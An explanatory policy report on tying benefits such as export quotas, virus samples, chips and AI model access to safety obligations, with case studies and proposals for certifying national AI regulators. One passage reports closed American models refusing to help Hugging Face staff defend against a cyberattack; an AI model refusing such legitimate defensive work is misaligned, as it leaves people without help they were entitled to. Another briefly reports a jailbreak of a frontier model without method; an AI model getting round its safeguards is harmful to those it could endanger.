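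At the end of 1999, American officials decided that working conditions in Cambodia did not justify the full bonus. They offered 5%, and added another 4% in 2000 after Cambodia agreed to factory inspections by the ILO. Cambodia's own labour inspectors were few and badly paid, and American unions would not have trusted their reports. The ILO had advised governments on labour inspection but had little experience of inspecting private factories itself.

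The bonus went to the country as a whole, so a factory that broke the law could use the extra quota that law-abiding factories had earned. The Cambodian government therefore gave export licences only to factories that admitted the ILO's monitors. The monitors made unannounced visits with a checklist of about 500 items. They gave each factory time to fix the problems they found, then published its name with a list of those that remained. Foreign buyers could read the reports and move their orders to other factories.

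Employment in Cambodia's garment industry grew from about 80,000 workers in 1998 to some 270,000 in 2004. Sandra Polaski, who had worked on the agreement as a US State Department official, judged it favourably in *Combining Global and Local Forces* (2006). She reported that most factories made progress between inspections, although excessive overtime and discrimination against union members persisted. The inspectors could do little about violence outside the factories. In January 2004 gunmen killed Chea Vichea, the leader of the country's best-known garment union.

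WTO members abolished their clothing quotas at the start of 2005, so the United States could no longer offer Cambodia a bonus quota. The government kept its licence rule, the ILO continued the inspections under the name Better Factories Cambodia, and exports grew until the 2008 financial crisis, although many people had expected buyers to leave for China and factories to stop cooperating. Buyers who feared bad publicity gave factories a reason to comply. But the United States and the European Union also imposed temporary limits on Chinese clothing during most of those years, which protected Cambodia from its strongest competitor.

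The programme stopped publishing the names of individual factories in 2006, which let researchers study whether publicity had affected compliance. Using inspection records, Ang, Brown and colleagues found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012) that compliance improved more slowly after the change, but factories generally did not return to their old practices. Factories that supplied reputation-conscious buyers complied better. The ILO started publishing names again in 2014, and Raymond Robertson, who also worked on the 2012 study, found in *Lights On* (2020) that compliance then rose.

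These data are unusually good for an international agreement, but they cannot show the effect of the whole package because every exporting factory had to accept inspections, leaving no similar Cambodian factories for comparison. They also omit any violations that managers hid from inspectors. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2013), a report by Stanford Law School's human rights clinic and the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, criticised the years of secrecy for protecting factories and brands from pressure. It described falling real wages and growing use of short-term contracts, which made workers easier to dismiss if they joined a union.

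The benefit in this case existed only because the United States restricted clothing imports. Incentives based on chip export licences have the same weakness. If the supplying country lifts its controls for everyone, perhaps to please its own chip makers, a licence is no longer a reward for testing models.

### Influenza samples for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia refused to send samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's laboratory network without a legally binding agreement on benefits, as *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* recounts. Vaccine makers use such samples to develop products that the country of origin might then be unable to afford. Developing countries wanted the contract accompanying each sample to guarantee them benefits and settle who could patent the results, while rich countries wanted it to cover neither subject. The two sides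 were still deadlocked in 2009 and reached a compromise in May 2011.

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011) covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, not seasonal flu. Countries "should" send samples to WHO's laboratory network quickly, "as feasible". A company outside the network that wants those samples must sign a contract with WHO. The framework therefore needed the countries where dangerous strains appear, the laboratories that study them and the companies that can make vaccines.

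A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two of six commitments. It can, for instance, donate 10% of its vaccine output during a pandemic, or reserve 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Under the contract, WHO can negotiate a figure from 5 to 20%. The other choices include supplying antivirals and licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that make other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one commitment from a separate list.

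The companies that use the network also share an annual payment to WHO, which the framework set at half of the network's running costs. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, and WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the companies' total yearly payment as $28 million. Part of the money is kept for responding to a pandemic, and the rest pays for laboratories, surveillance and preparation between pandemics.

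The conditions bind companies much more tightly than countries. A company without a contract should get no samples, and a company with samples may pass them only to others with contracts. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration. But WHO is supposed to distribute vaccines according to public health risk and need, so a country that withheld its viruses could still receive vaccines. The arrangement is therefore a package for manufacturers, who would be denied samples if they refused the terms, but only a loose understanding among governments. This may have been unavoidable, because refusing vaccines to an uncooperative country would harm its sick people and help the virus spread.

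Under the PIP Framework, WHO has collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and signed more than 100 contracts, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. Together, the contracts promise WHO about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Companies had also promised 250,000 diagnostic kits by December 2025. An expert review after the first five years called the framework an "essential instrument", according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*.

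The money has arrived, but the promised vaccines have not yet been due, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. In an emergency, the government of the country where the vaccine is made may want the first doses for its own citizens, and a contract between WHO and the manufacturer does not stop that government from blocking exports. India did this in 2021, when it held back exports of COVID-19 vaccine from the manufacturer that the international sharing scheme COVAX relied on most.

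*Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has as much bargaining power as the negotiators expected. The framework's standard contract leaves liability, termination and the governing law "to be agreed by the parties", so WHO has to negotiate these points with each company. In a crisis, WHO needs vaccines at least as much as the companies need its samples.

A company may not need a sample, because scientists can read a virus's genetic sequence and post it online, and a laboratory elsewhere can use it to rebuild the parts needed for a vaccine. The framework encourages laboratories to share sequence data, but *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that these data fall outside the framework's definition of the biological materials that the contracts cover. In 2011 governments could not agree on how to handle the data and asked WHO's director-general to consult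 advisers.

Before 2019, a manufacturer could have avoided a contract by paying someone else to work with the virus. The second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* includes a 2019 amendment that brings some indirect uses of the materials under the same terms as direct use.

An AI package that offered chips or model access could run into the sequence problem if the useful knowledge spread by other means. A developer that could download a comparable model for free would have little reason to accept testing in return for a licensed one.

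### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to a later annex. Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until they finish the annex, so the dispute is delaying duties they have already agreed to. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and ended a ninth round on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

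The 2025 agreement sets a target for vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output available to WHO as they produce it, and donate at least half of that. The 20% target is nearly twice the share of vaccines that WHO has secured for influenza. Governments still disagree about what would oblige a manufacturer to deliver.

The main dispute is over contracts. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, Buder (2026) reports that more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed complete standard contracts in December 2025, under which anyone who received a pathogen would accept enforceable duties from the start. South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also wants standard contracts to form the system's "legal backbone". The European Union and other industrialised countries would rather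 not impose full obligations on every user at the earliest stage of research, arguing that this could slow science, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. One alternative would put only minimum requirements in the annex and leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

In May 2026 governments added legally binding contracts to the negotiators' mandate. This makes a purely voluntary system less likely but does not settle what the contracts will contain.

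The Africa Group and the EU presented competing models in July. The Africa Group's would let countries keep control of their samples and raw data and provide access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU's would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules and offer different kinds of access. Both include binding contracts, a laboratory network to be coordinated by WHO, and permanent identifiers that link a genetic sequence to its sample. Buder notes that the two sides differ on whether users should have to register, whether they could download raw data, and when their obligations would begin.

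Scientists already share pathogen genetic data on different terms. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* (2026) compares data from two recent outbreaks, both published on the platform Pathoplexus. Swiss-based researchers released a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo published an Ebola virus sequence with limits on its use. It would be hard for any annex to force all such databases into a single model.

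Negotiators also disagree about money. Some governments want companies to pay only enough to run the system, while others want payments to rise with sales of products developed from the shared material. Positions have shifted more on when companies would share products. The EU has shown some willingness to have them do so during the more frequent international health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic.

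Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September round also left open which pathogens the annex would cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom an expert advisory group would report to. Diplomats described the talks as calm and felt no need to rush.

Meanwhile, the United States, which left WHO in January 2026, has offered many of the same countries bilateral agreements that provide health aid in return for pathogen samples and data. Health Policy Watch counted nearly three dozen signed by late April. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, compares such deals to termites in the wood of the multilateral system. The deals improve both sides' alternatives to the annex, because countries can get aid without waiting for it and American researchers can get samples without accepting its terms.

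James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that governments have picked the wrong benefit to withhold. Access to pathogens gives weak leverage, he says, because several countries may hold the same one and share it freely, and proving which company used which sequence may be technically impractical. He would attach the obligations to market authorisation, the approval a manufacturer needs before it can sell a product, since a company can replace its source of a virus more easily than it can replace the European market.

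Love's proposal would avoid the tracking problem, but it would shift most of the enforcement power to the rich countries whose companies would have to share, because countries where outbreaks begin are often small markets. Rich countries' governments would have to threaten to keep a vaccine from their own citizens during a pandemic, and a manufacturer might reasonably doubt that they would.

### How much can four cases show?

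The four completed agreements suggest that a benefit works better when a party cannot get it elsewhere, but each result has another plausible explanation.

| Agreement | What could a party that refused the duty lose? | Could it get this elsewhere? | What else may explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and related products, and money from the Fund | Less easily as more countries joined | Affordable substitutes and large health benefits |
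| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civil nuclear trade, mostly after 1992 | Often before 1992, and India could again from 2008 | Military alliances and little wish for a bomb |
| US–Cambodia textile agreement | Extra export quota | Not in the American market before 2005 | Buyers' fear of bad publicity, and limits on Chinese exports |
| Influenza framework | Virus samples from WHO's network | Increasingly, through genetic sequences | No pandemic has tested the vaccine promises |

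Someone negotiating an AI agreement could find support for almost any design in this table. The Montreal Protocol seems to support trade penalties, but India and China, the countries that mattered most for its future, held out until they were offered money. Cambodia's case seems to support small rewards and published inspections, but there the stronger party was buying clothes from a country that posed no threat to it, whereas the United States and China would be bargaining over a technology that each regards as important to its security.

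People also tend to choose these cases because they know the agreements survived. Without a list of failed packages, like the one Poast compiled for alliance talks, four well-known treaties cannot show how often packages succeed.

Some agreements with similar terms were less successful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons and promises its members cooperation in peaceful biology, much as the NPT does for nuclear energy, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built a large weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light only through defectors. The United States later rejected a verification plan, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

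The Cali Fund, launched in 2025, asks companies that profit from the genetic data of plants, animals and microbes to help pay for conserving nature. Governments expected it to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). Payment is voluntary, and companies can use the databases for free whether or not they contribute. The influenza framework, which required companies to sign a contract to get samples, collected $350 million from a similar industry for a similar purpose.

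That comparison makes a good case for excludable benefits, though the two funds also differ in age and in how many companies they ask to pay. Hoffman and colleagues' broader review of 224 treaty evaluations, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), gives some support for the same view. It found that trade and finance treaties usually had their intended effects, while treaties on security, human rights and the environment mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature studied that seemed to make treaties more effective. However, governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, so adding it to an AI agreement they did not want might have a smaller effect or lead fewer of them to sign.

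## Which AI benefits can be offered, and who wants them?

The United States offered Cambodia bigger clothing quotas, and the members of the ozone treaty offered India and China money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible benefits for AI into three groups: the resources that developers use to build AI systems, access to the finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. A country might share these to help poorer countries grow, or to help them build and regulate AI without relying on foreign suppliers. It might also want something in return, such as support for its foreign policy or a promise to follow safety rules.

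To enforce a safety duty, a supplier must be able to withdraw the benefit it offers in return. This can conflict with the aims of a government that wants independence, which will most value benefits that nobody can withdraw.

### An inventory of benefits

Negotiators could offer model weights, access to a hosted model, or both. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's involvement. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet.

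| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Who controls it | Can the giver take it back? | How it loses value | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Can train or run any model | Chip makers and exporting governments | Only future shipments | Faster chips appear, though shortages can raise prices | High, since the owner decides how to use them |
| Rented computing power | Same uses, without building a data centre | Cloud companies and the governments that regulate them | Yes, quickly | Slowly, if the provider upgrades | High, but lower if the provider checks the work |
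| Access to a hosted model | Advanced AI with little investment | The developer and its government | Yes, at once | Quickly, as free models improve | Users may get past the safeguards |
| Model weights | A model to run and adapt without permission | The developer, until it releases them | No | Quickly, as newer models appear | High, since copies spread and users can modify them |
| Finished applications | Help with one task, such as diagnosis | The application's developer | Yes, if hosted | Slowly, while the need lasts | Low |
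| Money | Whatever the recipient wants to buy | Legislatures and companies | Only future payments | Slowly, through inflation | Low, unless it buys chips |
| Training and joint research | Skilled people and local expertise | Universities, companies and governments | Only future places | When graduates emigrate | Moderate and lasting |
| Tariff cuts and market entry | More sales for exporters | Governments and regulators | Yes, within trade law | When competitors get the same terms | Very low |

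Chips normally lose value as faster ones appear, but scarcity can push their prices up anyway. *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* (Sen) cites a Reuters report on the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington allows some Chinese companies to buy. In late October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly triple the price a year earlier.

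Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in January 2025, equal to 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, so discounted access to a hosted model, though valuable then, could be worth little by the time a treaty took effect.

Some benefits are worth little without others. Countries need engineers to use chips, and they need a reliable internet connection to use online services, which about a third of the world's people lack. Training engineers helps a country only if they stay. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India remained there.

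Money avoids these problems because the recipient can spend it on whatever is missing, but governments often fail to deliver it. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Companies have also proved unreliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that any excess would go to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

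### Why are the most valuable benefits often the most dangerous?

Chips and model weights are valuable because the recipient can do almost anything with them, including secretly building a dangerous model, which safety obligations are meant to prevent. Tariff cuts do not create this risk directly, because selling more shirts or cars helps a country train a better model only if it spends the money on chips.

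The difference affects how much the supplier must trust the recipient. In the four-party example, state A gains 3 points a year if its rival, B, keeps the safety duty. Suppose there is a probability *q* that B will secretly skip the testing, which would make the duty worthless to A. If A had offered a tariff cut that cost it 2 points, B's cheating would leave A at −2. A would then accept the package if

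3(1 − *q*) − 2*q* > 0, or *q* < 60%

If A had offered chips and B used them to train a dangerous model, A might lose 8 points. It would then accept only if

3(1 − *q*) − 8*q* > 0, or *q* < 27%

A could offer a tariff cut to a government it expected to cheat half the time, but it could not offer chips to the same government without much better inspections.

Dennis and colleagues describe a second danger, which arises even if no one cheats. Extra resources may bring more developers into competition at the frontier, and each may then feel pressure to cut its testing short. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can encourage a country to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided, because it has a better chance of winning. But sharing could also have the opposite effect, since a country that trusted the leader to share AI's benefits might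 decide that racing was not worth the risk.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes sharing benefits, such as healthcare software, from sharing power, such as unmonitored use of the best American models. Sharing power changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. The essay suggests that the United States might have to share power if it wanted China to stop building the most advanced systems altogether. Testing models and reporting incidents would require China to give up much less, so a package limited to those duties might need to offer only benefits. But China could demand much more if it saw foreign testing as a threat to its security.

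### Chips, supervised access or finished applications?

A supplier can reduce the danger by keeping the chips and renting out their computing power. If it ships the chips, it must rely on the buyer's promises or on inspectors. Dennis and colleagues mention future chips that could enforce limits on their own use, but these need much more research. When computing power is rented, the cloud company can analyse what kind of work its chips are doing, look for signs that a customer is training a high-risk model, and end the rental.

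Access to a hosted model gives the supplier still more control. The supplier can block dangerous answers, watch for misuse, and let customers use the model without letting them copy or retrain it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that a supplier could offer a model from one to three generations behind its best, or slow down access. Each restriction would make the offer less attractive. A government might not want its ministries to send their work to a foreign company that keeps records of it. Even ordinary customers may object. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that keeping users' data for 30 days to study attempts at misuse carries "real costs" for the company.

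Finished applications are the safest of the three. A tool that helps doctors read scans cannot easily be turned into a weapon, and a poorer country may need it more than a data centre. But a rival power with its own developers would have little reason to accept a testing obligation in return for such a tool.

Governments have also had trouble controlling rented computing power. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could rent time on the same chips in Southeast Asian data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. In November 2026 the department issued a rule restricting such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data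 centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran.

The November rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. This could give the United States some power over chips after delivery, but only if it can find out who is renting them. The rule relies heavily on data centres to check who owns their customers, and a customer could hide behind an intermediary.

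### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known case of the US applying export controls to a specific frontier model.

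Anthropic said that the government did not explain its security concern in detail in its letter. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic said that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find, though the company was assessing its own product. It also conceded that probably no developer could currently protect a model perfectly against jailbreaks, so no supplier could promise that supervised access would be entirely safe.

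The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

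A government can therefore grant or withhold access to models that private companies own. In principle, Washington could promise access to a country whose developers accept testing and withdraw it if they stop. But the June order cut off American customers along with everyone else, and a government would hesitate to cause that much disruption at home over a minor breach abroad, such as a late incident report. To make the threat believable, it would need a way to cut off one country at a time.

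The order also gave foreign governments a reason to doubt any American offer of access. Their citizens lost access to the models because of a dispute between Washington and an American company, not because of anything those governments had done. If a country can lose the benefit while keeping its promises, it has less reason to keep them. Sobhan notes that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and cited that power to argue for Europe's own AI industry. An agreement could reduce this fear by listing the grounds for suspension and requiring advance notice, though officials might refuse any delay if they believed a model was helping attackers.

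### What other suppliers offer

A country that fears an American cut-off can download a Chinese open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and no government can revoke the copy. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but American companies use these models too. Airbnb reportedly uses one from Alibaba for customer service.

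Open models can also be more useful to people whose legitimate requests are blocked by an American model's safeguards. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, described to the UN Security Council how his staff tried to defend the company against a cyberattack in the summer of 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, closed American models refused to help, so the staff used an open Chinese one.

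The United States could try to persuade its partners to give up Chinese models, but MacCarthy doubts that they would agree when they might suddenly lose access to American ones. American companies have also released open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, which reached users in more than 150 countries.

Open models weaken an offer of model access much more than an offer of chips, because a country still needs chips to run them, and Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia's. The supply of open models could also shrink. MacCarthy writes that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. If it does, the best free models may fall further behind, which would make supervised access to American models a stronger offer again.

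### What would each party ask for?

China wants looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among President Xi's main requests at his September 2026 summit with President Trump. Yet Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 chips that Washington already permits. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China but gave no reason.

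Chinese companies want American chips. They have bid up the price of H200 servers and ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that meets American export rules. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, citing Bloomberg, values these orders at about $70 billion. The buyers expect to receive only around 1% of the chips over the next four months because Nvidia cannot make enough, so low deliveries are weak evidence about demand.

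The Chinese government says it worries about depending on American technology, and it has encouraged companies to use domestic processors. It might still ask for looser export controls because it wants newer chips, or the freedom to decide which ones to import. It may place even more value on access to the machines and memory that Chinese firms need to make their own chips, since American restrictions on both limit their output. Easing those restrictions would be more dangerous for the United States than selling finished chips, because it would also weaken any later threat to stop selling them.

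A Gulf investor is likely to want large data centres on its own territory. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht says that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, wants to use the Stargate UAE data-centre project to provide AI services to the region and eventually train its own models. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, not stated Emirati policy. If it is right, G42 would have little interest in finished applications and could afford to turn down small sums of money. The supplier would keep some influence, because even data centres advertised as "sovereign" need maintenance and a continuing supply of models, as Leicht notes.

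Middle-income states vary more in what they want. India's national AI programme builds local applications on open-source models, which suggests it values control over how it adapts them. Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body of 29 countries that China launched in July 2026 and presents as a way to share AI. According to Roytburg, Pakistan warned the Security Council that governments should not use safety as a reason to deny technology to others. A government with that worry might prefer a training programme or a guaranteed supply of computing power to a revocable subscription, even if the subscription gave it a more capable model.

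The November rule may have given four middle-income states a new benefit to ask for, which is easier access to advanced chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, along with wealthier Singapore, now need American licences to receive these chips, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The US government justified this by the risk that the chips would be diverted elsewhere, but it could now offer to relax the requirement in return for safety testing. Dennis and colleagues warn about this tactic, in which a powerful state restricts a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade and then offers to ease the restriction. The five countries might sign, but they would be accepting safety testing to regain access they had before the rule.

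Chip makers want access to more markets, but that access is worth less to a company that cannot fill its existing orders. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) quotes Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in March 2026 that Trump wanted the company to compete worldwide and "not concede those markets unnecessarily". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other buyers were waiting. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia may not lobby very hard for a package that opens new markets, and any chips the package promises to one country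 will leave fewer for others.

Developers want to keep their foreign customers and to know when a government might cut them off. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to act through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the process behind the limits on GPT-5.6 was not quite optimal. A package could guarantee both companies that they would lose foreign customers only for stated reasons and after a hearing. This guarantee would cost the US government no money, but it would limit the discretion officials used in June.

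## How would states make chips or market access depend on safety checks?

A package needs a standard that a country can meet in advance, someone to decide whether the country has met it, and a known procedure for withdrawing and restoring access. The discretion that US officials used against Anthropic in June 2026 is not enough.

In the four-party example, state A supplies state C's chips. Suppose governments agree that developers must test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and must report serious incidents within three days. C puts both duties into law and sets up a regulator. When a developer in C trains a model above that threshold, an accredited laboratory tests it and sends the regulator the results. An international agency then reads C's law, checks a sample of the regulator's files and publishes a finding that C meets the standard. A relies on that finding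 to license chip exports to C, three months' supply at a time.

The agency returns every year. On its third visit it discovers that a developer trained a large model without testing it, and that C's regulator knew and did nothing. It gives C 90 days to fix this. When C misses the deadline, the agency withdraws its finding and A stops issuing licences, although the chips already in C keep running. C's regulator then fines the developer, orders the test and hires more staff. The agency confirms this on another visit, and A starts issuing licences again.

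C lost its access because its regulator failed, not because one company broke the rules. If the regulator had itself caught the company, C would probably have kept its certificate.

Governments already run a cycle like this for airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its own airlines, but it cannot ground them. National regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, decide which foreign airlines may fly in. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country falls into Category 2 if, for example, it lacks the necessary laws or its aviation authority lacks technical expertise.

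The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA sent experts to help Mexico's regulator and restored the top rating in September 2023.

Thailand waited much longer. ICAO announced a serious concern about Thai oversight in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025, more than seven years later. The two bodies were not assessing exactly the same things, but access to chips could be delayed in a similar way. If A keeps the right to make its own assessment, the international agency's certificate is only a recommendation, and a government that has one could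 still wait years for chips.

The European Union can let companies back one at a time. The European Commission barred TAAG, Angola's national airline, in July 2007 and every other Angolan airline in November 2008. In July 2009 it let TAAG fly to Europe again under restrictions, while the others stayed barred. The EU also acts without waiting for ICAO. It has barred Armenian airlines since June 2020, but according to the Commission, an ICAO audit did not find a serious deficiency in how Armenia certified its airlines until early 2024.

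### Certifying countries instead of companies

The best-developed AI version of this system is certification of jurisdictions, the earlier example of participation linkage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes it in full. The proposed International AI Organization would check whether a country's rules for non-military AI, and its enforcement of them, meet minimum standards. The country's own regulator would oversee the companies.

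The main reason to certify national regulators instead of inspecting developers directly is secrecy. International inspectors would learn how the most advanced developers build their models, and some governments might join mainly to get that information. Under certification, an American regulator would see American secrets, and the international body would learn only whether the regulator was competent. The standards could still reveal some secrets. For instance, to decide how much computing power makes a model worth testing, the international body has to know how efficiently the best developers now use it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the body could sometimes adopt a standard that a leading state recommends without hearing the technical reasons, although they expect such a standard to persuade fewer governments.

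A country without the staff to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, and would then only have to impose the penalties. This would make joining cheaper, and other members might trust the results more.

Under the paper's outline, a certified country's law could require licences for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, any company training such models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers. The country would also need liability rules so that people harmed by a model could claim damages.

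Two other systems helped shape the plan. The International Maritime Organization audits how governments regulate ships that fly their flags, and ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from countries that do badly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists. It checks both a country's laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 specified results. An AI organisation would also need to check results as well as laws, because a country could quickly copy a model law and never enforce it.

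The record of these systems is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the money-laundering standards in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much money criminals still launder.

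#### How would the trade limits work?

Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. In the stronger version, a country must write both restrictions into its own law to be certified.

This stronger version is meant to solve a familiar problem with sanctions: a government normally has to decide to impose them, and its exporters will lobby against it. Under the rule, if C loses its certificate, A's law already blocks the trade. To keep trading, A would have to change its law, which would put its own certificate at risk. But if one very large market left the agreement, others might follow, since their certificates would now be worth less. Trager and colleagues accept that a few such departures could start a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement.

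The import limit may be the harder of the two to apply. A customs officer can identify a chip, but not a car whose designers used an uncertified model. The timber trade handles a similar problem by tracking certified wood from company to company. Trager and colleagues mention digital equivalents, but admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. The problem has grown since 2023, because American companies now build on free Chinese models. If China were uncertified, a strict reading of the rule would bar much of what Chinese factories make, as well as products that members' own firms built with Chinese models. A limit covering only AI models and services would be easier to enforce, but outsiders would have less to lose.

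Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in their summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that it could begin with "just a few major players" and grow as trade limits drew others in. A hypothetical example shows why the size of the first group matters. Suppose state B would lose 5 points a year if every foreign market closed to its AI products, and 2 points a year if it met the standard. If the coalition buys 30% of those exports, B would lose only 1.5 points by staying out, so it does. At 50%, it would lose 2.5 points, so it joins. Until the coalition's share reaches 40%, its members give up trade with B and get no extra testing in return.

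### Proposals that start from the chip supply

Two other plans rely on chips, which a few allied countries already control. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, set out one of them in his essay *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI for safety, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and coordinating to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. The last commitment would rely on their control of chips.

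O'Keefe's plan gives an importing country more than Trager's does, because it requires suppliers to share. Under Trager's plan, an importing country mostly keeps trade it already has, although the organisation, or a separate one, would also work to spread safe AI. But O'Keefe's essay is a framework rather than a draft treaty, so the members would still have to decide how much each owed and who could complain if a supplier shared too little.

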